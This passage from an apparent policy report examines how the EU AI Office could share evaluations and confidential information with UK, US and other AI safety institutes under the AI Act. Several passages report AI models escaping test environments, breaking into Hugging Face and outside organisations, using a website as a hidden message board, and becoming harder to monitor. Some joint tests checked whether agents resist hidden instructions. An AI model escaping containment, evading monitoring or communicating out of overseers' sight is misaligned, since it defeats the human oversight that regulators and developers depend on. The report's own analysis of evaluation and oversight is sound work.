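| What they changed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Model E solved 67.5 percent of attempts on InterCode and 10.5 percent on Cybench |
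| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39.1 percent; Model F changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts, from 5 to 10 | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Instructions to reason in a particular way | No significant improvement |
| Removal of one tool | The agents usually found another way but used far more tokens |

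Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Model F probably changed little because two other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, whereas Model E had no such limits. Giving both models the same temperature therefore did not give them the same amount of randomness. (The report's closing recommendations name Model F as the one that got worse, which contradicts its own detailed analysis.)

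The token limit also affected the models differently. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench puzzles, often after repeating the same steps, but doubling the token budget barely helped. Model F was more likely to stop early.

A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. These included missing files and broken internet connections, though the agents could often have worked around them. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" that was actually called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An institute that corrected the file name would have reported higher capability for the same model.

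Adan and colleagues count four AI Office staff among the authors. They classify the AI Office's role as "execution without design", meaning that it ran tests that others had designed. This was still useful practice, because a little over a year later the AI Office gained the power to evaluate companies' models itself, and it will have to defend its methods if a company challenges a result.

### Why scores can still differ after the bugs are fixed

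In the fraud and leaks strand, the two agents together scored about 3 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50 percent, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 8 points. The gap is therefore too small to show that the agents are less safe in Hindi, especially as each score came from a single run.

Institutes also have to decide what counts as success when an agent gets several attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not others. A puzzle it solved three times out of ten counts as 0.3 of a success in an average, but as a full success if solving it once is enough. The average is more useful for judging reliability, though one success may be all that matters for a hacker who can keep trying.

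Ungradable answers cause a similar problem. The report on the agent exercise gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1 percent in the Farsi chapter and 60 percent in the French chapter, possibly because the two teams treated ungradable answers differently. If Model A passed 89 of the 156 tasks, its rate was 57.1 percent, but leaving out eight ungradable tasks would raise it to 60.1 percent.

A model can also score low for dangerous behaviour because it is incompetent. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that the agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi, so they often failed to finish the harmful task. The team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. A safety certificate based on that result could be out of date after the next upgrade.

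### From a shared test to a standard

Before a joint test can become part of a standard, other laboratories must be able to repeat it and get similar results, which requires complete documentation. Somebody must also decide what result is acceptable, and the members of a standards body must then agree on the text.

| Step | Progress in the network by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Guidance on repeated runs, settings and graders |
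| Documentation | Agreement on what to record, but not on how flexible a report template should be |
| Agreed thresholds | None known |
| Consensus in a standards body | No known proposal to one |

The network has made the most progress on repeatability and documentation. UK AISI's February 2026 post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left five questions open, including how much detail to publish about dangerous capabilities and how to test a complete AI system instead of just the model inside it.

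In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading, and much of its advice addresses problems from the joint exercises:

- Run each test item several times, and report the uncertainty.
- Improve the instructions on one set of questions, and report the score on another that the evaluators have not looked at.
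- Check a sample of the AI grader's decisions against human ones.
- Record the model version, the company hosting the model, the code and all the settings.
- Keep the grading the same for every model, but adapt the instructions if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The last recommendation partly settles the disagreement over SQuAD2.0. An institute may give a model more help than another does, as long as the help suits the purpose of the test and the institute documents it. Institutes with different purposes will still get different scores, but readers will be able to see why.

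However, the document has a narrow scope. It leaves out agents, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, all of which matter for judging systemic risk under the AI Act. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers no help with thresholds. It refers readers elsewhere for the design of secure test environments for agents, a pressing subject since the Hugging Face break-in that month. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That post also mentions the need to coordinate with standards bodies but describes no specific proposal to one.

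JTC 21 is not known to have used any of the network's results. This is unsurprising because the network has tested general-purpose models, which JTC 21's standards do not cover. Some lessons would still apply, though. For example, an accuracy standard that relied on an AI grader would need the same checks against human judgement.

The code of practice is a better match, but so far the network has borrowed from the code rather than the reverse. A footnote in the best-practice document cites the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. The code was published a week before the results of the agent exercise, so it could not have drawn on the published report. The AI Office could now use the network's document to help explain what makes an evaluation reproducible. A company that has signed the code would probably have to do more than follow that document, because the code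 requires more than best practice.

The strongest influence on the document was American, as it builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's draft guidance on automated testing. If NIST later takes that guidance to an international standards committee, some of the network's methods could reach Europe that way. Industry has also shown signs of interest. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, links to the report on the multilingual exercise.

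### How much the network settles

For the AI Office, the network is probably the easiest place to cooperate with the institutes. The network's guidance creates no legal duties, and the AI Office does not have to promise anything about European standards, which it does not control. The exercises relied heavily on open models, which the members could test without special permission from the developers. The reports on the multilingual and agent exercises also did not show which model got which score, so the AI Office did not have to publicly judge a company it might later have to investigate. Bilateral agreements would involve more negotiation about each side's obligations.

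The arrangement also accommodates the US institute, which, according to NIST, takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Even so, the institute and the AI Office both belong to the group that agreed on the eight points. They would have been very unlikely to agree if the points had included a limit on how capable a model may be at hacking before its developer has to act.

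Critics can fairly say that the network has avoided the hardest questions. It has no agreed thresholds, and its guidance does not yet cover agents. After the Seoul meeting, three of the five open questions were covered only by papers from individual members: Singapore on testing complete systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to do first when resources are short. Some proposals would give an international body more authority to decide such matters.

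Adan and colleagues complain instead that the members do not share control equally. In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. The AI Office is in a better position than Kenya because it has run models itself, but it has not led an exercise either.

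The criticism that the network settles little applies more to thresholds than to methods. If the AI Office decided that a model was too dangerous, its developer could point to the pilot and argue that different instructions would have produced a score almost ten points lower. The AI Office would have a better answer if it had followed a procedure that nine other governments had also accepted. So guidance with no legal force could still help it enforce the law. But once the AI Office used the guidance against an American company, the US institute might become more careful about what it agreed to next.

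## Sharing confidential information and accepting each other's evaluations

The network's joint exercises relied heavily on open models, which anyone can download, so the members had few company secrets to protect. Much of the information that the AI Office and the institutes could usefully share is more sensitive, such as flaws in an unreleased model, incident reports or details of a developer's security. A body that holds such information has limited freedom to pass it on, whether it obtained the information by legal order or by agreement with a company.

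### What the AI Office can obtain

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

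Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check compliance, but only if it has first requested information under Article 91 and the answers were not enough. It can also test the model to investigate systemic risks, most likely after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access to a model can mean. The Commission may ask for:

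- the interface that outside software uses to send the model questions
- the source code and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces
- the computers that host the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs

The AI Office can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, because a company that could read the test questions might work out what the Office was looking for.

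In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union rewrote Article 75 and added Article 75a. Both apply to AI systems, not to models. For example, OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models. The AI Office supervises those models under Articles 91 and 92, and the chatbot under Article 75.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Article 91 | Article 75a(3), by a request that the company may decline or by a binding decision |
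| Access | Article 92 | Article 75a(6), with explanations from the company |
| Entry to business premises | No such power in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, within the EU |
| Outside help | Independent experts | Independent experts and auditors, and staff lent by national authorities |
| Limit on using the information | General confidentiality rules | The same rules, plus a ban on using it for anything but the Act's purposes |

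The Office can also order the operator of such a system to keep data it might otherwise delete. If the operator ignores a binding decision, it risks a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that would be up to €5 million a day.

### What the AI Office may pass on

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and security interests. They may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

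As an exception, Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The Commission is not known to have concluded such an arrangement for the UK or US institute.

An arrangement alone might not be enough, because on an ordinary reading neither institute is a regulatory authority, a term the Act does not define. The UK institute is part of the science ministry and cannot make or enforce rules for developers. The US institute belongs to NIST, which calls itself a non-regulatory agency. The clause also closely resembles one in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, where the natural American counterpart is the Food and Drug Administration, which is a regulator.

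The clause could be read more broadly. The institutes do much of the same technical work for their governments as the AI Office does for the Commission, and the clause is presumably meant to let authorities dealing with the same products share information. But the wording would support a company that objected to the exchange, so the Commission would be taking a legal risk to help a foreign body.

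The Commission could instead make the arrangement with the ministry that oversees each institute. The US Commerce Department does regulate, since it controls exports. This would solve the legal problem but create a commercial one, because developers' secrets would go to the department whose reported export order took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

Consent is probably the safest basis for sharing confidential information, and competition authorities have relied on it for decades. When two large companies merge, they often sign waivers that let officials in Brussels and Washington discuss the case. An AI developer could do the same after an incident, and might prefer that to answering the same questions for several governments. It would have less reason to agree if it expected one of those governments to fine it.

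The Commission may also be able to send urgent warnings without an arrangement. Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect its existing rights to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". That phrase probably refers mainly to cooperation inside the EU, and the provision creates no new rights. Still, it would help an official who needed to warn the UK about an attack in progress. Article 78 also does not prevent the AI Office from sharing its test methods, or general lessons that reveal no company's secrets.

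Article 75a(8) sets another condition for information about AI systems. The AI Office may use what it collects under that article "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The Office could arguably show a foreign institute some records from a chatbot to get help in judging whether the chatbot complied with the Act, but it could not send the same records so that the institute could advise its own government. The condition does not cover the answers and test results that the Office gets under Articles 91 and 92, which the institutes would most like to see, but Article 78 protects those anyway.

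### What the institutes see through agreements

In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It said it would work closely with the UK institute when giving the companies feedback, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an unreleased model from each company. The companies had therefore accepted that one government's findings would reach another, though neither institute could fine them.

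The AI Office's position is weaker before a model's release. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen well before release. But the notification does not let anyone test the model. For a few weeks or months, an institute whose agreement with the provider allows early testing may be the only public body that knows what a new model can do.

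Under an agreement, the company can offer a version with more safeguards or allow too little time for evaluation. The AI Office is in the stronger position after release.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. European officials wanted to know what the model could do to European networks, but the Commission's powers over model providers would not start until August.

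Agreements on early access are meant for restricted models such as Mythos. An institute with a standing agreement already had people, secure computers and a contact at the company, while the EU had to negotiate from the beginning. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, but its job is to help defend networks, and its access does not mean that the AI Office can run its own tests for systemic risk.

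The EU was still relying on negotiation in July. The Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI consisted mostly of recommendations, and Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) treated negotiated access to models like Mythos as a sign of technological dependence. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* mentioned contacts with AI companies and "our international partners" but did not name an institute.

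The powers that began in August would have helped if Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market, which might include supplying it to even a few European organisations. If the company had kept the model to itself or supplied it only to American users, the AI Office would have had a much weaker case. An American export order could also forbid the company to hand over what a European decision required. In either situation, the Office would again depend on the goodwill of the company or the US government.

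### The Commission's questions after the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. These incidents gave the AI Office its first chance to use its new powers and a natural occasion to work with the institutes.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August. It asked the developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the way their models were used after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The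 Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

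OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that helps to improve AI.

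In November the Commission asked the two companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission officially confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

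The Commission is not known to have involved any foreign institute in these inquiries. The closest equivalent was the scientific panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity and have signed declarations of confidentiality. An institute could have helped, for instance by trying to reproduce an escape or by comparing what OpenAI had told each government. The Commission's questions about the number of incidents and the changes to safety practices would have been just as relevant to the UK. But OpenAI's replies are confidential, so Article 78 would apply to them, and the Commission would have needed either an arrangement with a qualifying authority or the company's consent to share them.

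#### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can pursue these cases. Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts testing before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable argument if the same company already has a similar model on the EU market. The provider of a released model must keep assessing and reducing that model's risks, and a serious failure during a test can reveal a weakness in how the company does that. The argument is weaker for a wholly new model that nobody outside the company has used. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, and it is far from certain that an accidental escape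 would count as one.

The answer directly affects the institutes. If the lawyers are right, the EU cannot compel a developer to disclose what happened inside its laboratory, and voluntary agreements remain the main way governments can examine models before release. If the Commission wins, developers will have to assume that anything that happens in a test, including a joint test with an institute, could become part of a European case.

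### Do companies tell a tester less if a regulator may find out?

Developers have reason to share less with an institute whose findings might reach the AI Office, so some people argue that the institutes should avoid working with the Office.

Evidence from 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. If a company tells a regulator only what it thinks it must, it might well become more guarded with an institute that talks to the regulator.

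A more innocent explanation may be that OpenAI read an unclear rule in its own favour, as companies usually do. The Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", and it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI maintained that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

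However, some AI developers have cooperated with the EU before they were required to. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA even though the agency supports the department that enforces the Act, and that department would soon be able to demand access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents before it formally required them. Some developers stayed in such close contact with the Commission that it saw no need to send them a request. Cooperating with a regulator can benefit a company, especially one that expects to be investigated anyway.

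None of this shows what companies told the UK or US institute. Settling the matter would require comparing an institute's access before and after August 2026, and no such comparison has been published. OpenAI's reporting is only indirectly relevant, because it is evidence about how a company behaves towards a regulator.

The argument is also incomplete because the AI Office can get much information from the company itself. If the UK institute sends a developer a report on its model, the Commission can probably demand the developer's copy under Article 91, since it needs such material to judge whether the company has assessed the model's risks properly. The institute's promise of secrecy would not prevent this. In August, the Commission already came close to requesting such reports when it asked about outside evaluators and their recommendations. So withholding a report from the AI Office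 may do little to protect the company.

A company worried that an institute will pass findings to the EU AI Office would probably try to avoid having them written down. It could ask for an oral briefing, or for a report that describes a weakness only in general terms. That would make faults harder to fix, because engineers need the details. An institute could reduce the risk by agreeing with the company in advance on what it may send to the AI Office and when. For example, it might share methods freely but withhold an unfixed flaw unless the company consents or the public is in danger.

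### What happens to a report that an institute hands over

An institute that gave its findings to the AI Office could not count on keeping them from the company concerned. A company facing a fine has the right to defend itself, and it needs to see the evidence to do so.

Under the European Commission's rules, a company has at least 21 days to respond after the Commission sends it preliminary findings, and it can ask for access to the file. It receives every document that the findings cite, with other people's secrets redacted. The company may also hire a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to see the unredacted file, on condition that they do not show it to the company. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission a document for these proceedings accepts that the company may get access to it in this way.

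This is a particular problem for tests with secret questions. An institute might spend a year writing 200 questions about dangerous biology. If its results became central evidence, the company's technical experts would want to check whether the questions were fair. The experts could not pass the questions to the company, but the institute might still be uneasy about showing them to people the company pays.

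The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the company's need for it in its defence. The file also excludes the Commission's correspondence with national authorities and "other competent authorities". It is unclear whether a foreign institute is one of those authorities, and about as unclear whether it is a regulatory authority under Article 78. Even where these protections apply, the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

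### Using a foreign evaluation as evidence

According to Uuk, several civil society groups complained in an open letter in November 2026 that the most demanding parts of the Act rest on companies' own declarations. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about evaluation results. The EU could get some of that capacity quickly by using the institutes' work. How far the AI Office can do so depends on whether it treats a foreign evaluation as evidence or as proof of compliance.

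| Use of the institute's work | Legal basis | Possible in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Office reads a published evaluation and weighs it with other evidence | No special rule needed | Yes |
| A company attaches the evaluation to its Model Report | Code of practice | Yes, if the company and the institute agree |
| The institute's staff test a model on the Commission's behalf | Article 92(2) | In principle, after a check of their independence |
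| The institute certifies a high-risk AI system | Article 39 | No, because there is no suitable agreement with the UK or the US |
| A pass from the institute automatically proves that a model complies | None | No |

The AI Office can treat an evaluation as evidence without anyone's permission. Suppose the UK institute reports that a model on sale in Europe broke into a simulated company network in 6 out of 20 attempts, while the developer rated the model's hacking ability as low in its own report. The AI Office could ask the developer to explain the difference, and run its own test if the explanation was poor. The scientific panel could also use the result to support a formal warning. The Office would never have to accept the institute's figure as correct, and the developer could argue that the test was unrealistic.

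A good result from an institute would help the developer for the same reason. It would make the developer's claim of low risk more believable, and an overworked AI Office might focus on other models. But it would not prevent the Office from investigating.

#### Independent experts under Article 92

The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI and be independent of every provider, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing act requires them to be European.

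When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with the provider concerned, or with another provider, in at least the previous twelve months, as well as any shared staff, management or resources. The rule targets consultants who earn money from the companies they assess, but it is awkward for the institutes, which can test unreleased models only because they have agreements with the developers. Such an agreement does not automatically disqualify an institute, and one that is unpaid and not legally binding should count for less than a consulting contract. The developer could still complain about the appointment, and the Commission can end it if the complaint clearly shows that the expert does not meet the criteria.

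The Commission normally picks experts through an open call, and may keep a standing list from which it can choose without another call. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or buy the service under the EU's procurement rules. An institute that wanted to be available in an emergency would therefore benefit from getting some of its staff onto the list beforehand.

Appointed experts owe confidentiality to the Commission, so a British official who tested a model for the AI Office would have to keep the results from colleagues at the UK institute. The institute might then see little benefit in lending a scarce specialist. Appointing former staff or academics who collaborate with an institute could work better, because the AI Office would get most of the expertise and nobody would have to keep secrets from an employer.

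#### Foreign certificates under Article 39

Recognition in the strict sense means that the EU accepts the result of a foreign test without a new examination. The Act provides for this only where a high-risk AI system needs an outside check before sale. European organisations called notified bodies carry out these checks, but Article 39 lets a body from another country do so if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, or equivalent ones.

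The UK and US institutes could not use Article 39 today. The EU's trade agreement with the UK does not provide for general recognition of each other's product checks, and the EU's 1998 recognition agreement with the US does not cover AI. Even with a new agreement, an institute would have to become a certification body, with liability insurance, fees and an appeals procedure, a role that suits private testing companies far better.

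General-purpose models do not need a certificate. Their providers assess the risks themselves and answer to the AI Office, so the Office has no foreign certificates to recognise. For the systems that the Office supervises under Article 75, the Commission must assign any required third-party assessment to a notified body designated under the Act, so it cannot choose a foreign institute just because it trusts that institute.

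### How an agreed standard would help

The AI Office currently has to examine each foreign evaluation from scratch. It needs to find out which version of the model the institute tested, what tools and instructions the model had, how many attempts it got, and what the testers counted as a success. The joint exercises showed how much such choices can change a score.

With an agreed standard, such as one for tests of hacking ability, the institute could declare that it had followed the standard and attach the required records. The Office would then check the records and perhaps repeat a small sample of the tests. In the example of the simulated network, the standard would already settle whether 20 attempts were enough and whether the model should have had internet access. To dispute the result, the developer would have to show that the institute had departed from the standard or that the result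 did not matter for the risk being assessed.

Common standards would also make it easier to protect confidential information. An institute could report a result in a standard form without revealing the test questions or the weaknesses it had found. The AI Office would learn, for example, that a model had exceeded a certain level on a recognised test, and could then use its own powers to get the details from the company. British and North American institutes would therefore have to share much less confidential information with the Office.

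Laboratories in other fields rely on accreditation as well as shared test methods. A laboratory that measures lead in toys, for example, is usually accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and accreditation bodies in many countries recognise each other's decisions. No comparable system exists for institutes that test advanced AI. Governments could build one on ISO/IEC 17025, but they would first need test methods stable enough for an assessor to check. Tests of advanced models currently go out of date within months.

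A standard would also leave the AI Office with the final decision. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, but the laboratory that ran the test gains no special status. The Office could accept that a model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts and still have to decide whether the developer's safeguards made that risk acceptable in Europe. The British government might reach a different conclusion from the same result.

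## Dealings with the UK, US and other institutes so far

The AI Office has no public memorandum or binding agreement with any AI safety institute. It has held talks with the US institute, run tests alongside the British and Australian ones, and met all of them in the international network. The UK institute has signed arrangements with its counterparts in the US, Canada and Australia.

The table lists the main dealings between the EU and countries that have institutes. In a statement of intent, leaders announce plans without legally committing to them. A memorandum is usually not legally binding either, but it tends to name the bodies that will cooperate and the work they will do.

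| Date | Partner | What happened | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 and 2023 | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada | Launch of digital partnerships that include AI | Statements of intent |
| 4–5 April 2024 | US | Promise of a dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute | Statement of intent |
| 11 July 2024 | US | Technical talks in Washington | Dialogue |
| November 2024 | UK | Coordination of the network's statement on assessing risks | Joint work |
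| 19 May 2025 | UK | "Reset" of relations between the EU and the UK | Statement of intent |
| July 2025 | UK, Australia and others | Results of joint tests of AI agents | Joint work |
| April 2026 | US | Talks about setting up a new digital dialogue | Dialogue, at a preparatory stage |
| July 2026 | Members of the network | First shared guidance on evaluations | Joint work |
| 20 November 2026 | UK | Plan for a digital partnership in 2027 that could cover AI safety | Statement of intent |
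| 4 December 2026 | UK | Agreement on British participation in EU civilian missions | Binding agreement, but not about AI |

### The United States: a dialogue in 2024

The first formal contact with the US institute came through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum where senior US and EU officials discussed trade and new technology. It met in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, six weeks after the decision creating the AI Office took effect. According to the White House's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the leaders of the AI Office and the US institute had briefed each other on their mandates. They now committed to a "Dialogue" in which their scientists would exchange information on benchmarks, risks and future trends.

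From the start, the dialogue was meant to advance a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI, which the US and EU considered essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between their systems and to cooperate on international standards. They also published an updated list of AI terms with common definitions. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, as expecting the dialogue to lead to "something much more tangible".

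The two sides had already gone further on semiconductors, with one administrative arrangement for warning each other of supply disruptions and another for sharing information about public subsidies. They intended to extend both for three years. The warning system had proved useful for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. A similar arrangement for dangerous AI models would have been valuable, but in April 2024 the AI Office had few staff, no powers over model providers and probably little information to share.

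The technical talks took place at the Commerce Department in Washington on 11 July. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, led them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three subjects:

- watermarking and other ways of showing where AI-made content comes from
- government computing infrastructure
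- AI for the good of society, in this case weather modelling

Weather scientists from both sides attended, including some from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Academics and civil society groups joined the session on watermarking.

The agenda was not closely related to the institutes' main work. Watermarking was relevant to the AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-made content, but improving weather forecasts does not require a safety institute. The two bodies may have chosen easy subjects for a first meeting. They also repeated their wish for an international network, which held its first meeting four months later and took over much of the technical cooperation. The AI Office and the US institute are not known to have held another bilateral session of this kind.

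### The US institute's new mandate

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the US institute and changed its tasks. The institute was to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It was also to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

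The department did not name the EU, but the AI Act is the most obvious example of foreign regulation that binds American developers. The AI Office's main American counterpart therefore has the job of opposing rules like those the Office enforces. In 2024, common standards were meant to keep the American and European systems from diverging, but under the new mandate the United States treats standards as a contest to win.

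A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that this put the international network in question because the institute no longer seemed interested in collaboration, "but in capture". The critic conceded that the earlier institute had also served American dominance.

The prediction has been only partly right. The US was the only network member that did not take part directly in the July 2025 agent exercise, although that may have had other causes. But it hosted the network's next meeting, in San Diego, and the guidance members completed in 2026 builds on an American draft. The institute's mandate also includes developing evaluation methods with other federal agencies, so it still has reason to compare methods with other testers. American officials can help the AI Office measure a model's hacking ability even if they oppose a European rule based on the result.

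### Trade disputes and the loss of the forum

American opposition to European digital rules goes well beyond AI. In February 2025 the White House warned in a memorandum that the US would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that it thought discriminated against American companies, and would respond with tariffs. It has since threatened tariffs of 100 percent on countries that introduce digital taxes. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) suggests that online safety rules may be even more contentious.

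The AI Office can easily get caught up in this. Most of the developers it supervises most closely are American, and the maximum fine depends on their worldwide turnover. If the Office fined an American developer for failing to protect a model against theft, it would regard the fine as a safety decision, but the White House could treat it as a European charge on an American exporter. Even if the US institute's scientists agreed with the Office about the security flaw, their government could still retaliate.

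The disputes have also coincided with the loss of the TTC, the forum that produced the 2024 dialogue. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková et al., 2026), a survey of the EU's AI partnerships with twelve countries, reports that the TTC is no longer active. In April 2026 the Commission said it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. It is unclear whether this would include AI safety or involve the US institute. A dialogue that also covers markets would give the Americans an obvious place to complain about the AI Act.

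Blablová and colleagues describe the United States as European AI's main partner and its greatest potential weakness. They point to June 2026, when a decision in Washington cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The EU wants American help to test models but also needs American permission to keep using them, which weakens its position in negotiations over safety rules.

### Before and after the midterm elections

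In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The UK was the US institute's oldest partner, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had met Donald Trump in New York that week. If the White House was willing to interrupt British testing, the AI Office could hardly expect better treatment for its own voluntary access.

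The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. The EU then renewed its push for global AI rules, hoping that a weaker president and public anger at technology companies would make agreement easier, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thought that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

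Von der Leyen's caution seems justified. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027. It will be able to hold hearings, set the institute's budget and pass laws, but the president can veto those laws and still controls the Commerce Department. Surveys suggest that some people voted Democratic because they were concerned about AI and data centres. Those voters might welcome stricter American rules without wanting the EU to fine American companies.

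As far as is known, the administration has not changed the US institute's international mandate since the election. The institute still had no permanent leader in November, so the AI Office's more immediate problem may be finding a counterpart there.

### The United Kingdom: joint work without a signed text

No formal agreement between the AI Office and the UK institute is public. Their known joint work has taken place through the network. Their staff probably also talk informally, which would rarely leave a public record.

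In March 2025, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues examined how the two bodies could work together in *Looking Ahead*. They found that the bodies' mandates overlapped and that the two shared various functions. They used four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The levels are useful because the two bodies do not need the same relationship in everything. For example, the bodies collaborated on the cybersecurity tests, but as far as the public record shows, the AI Office has kept its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic separate.

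#### The contrast with the UK-US memorandum

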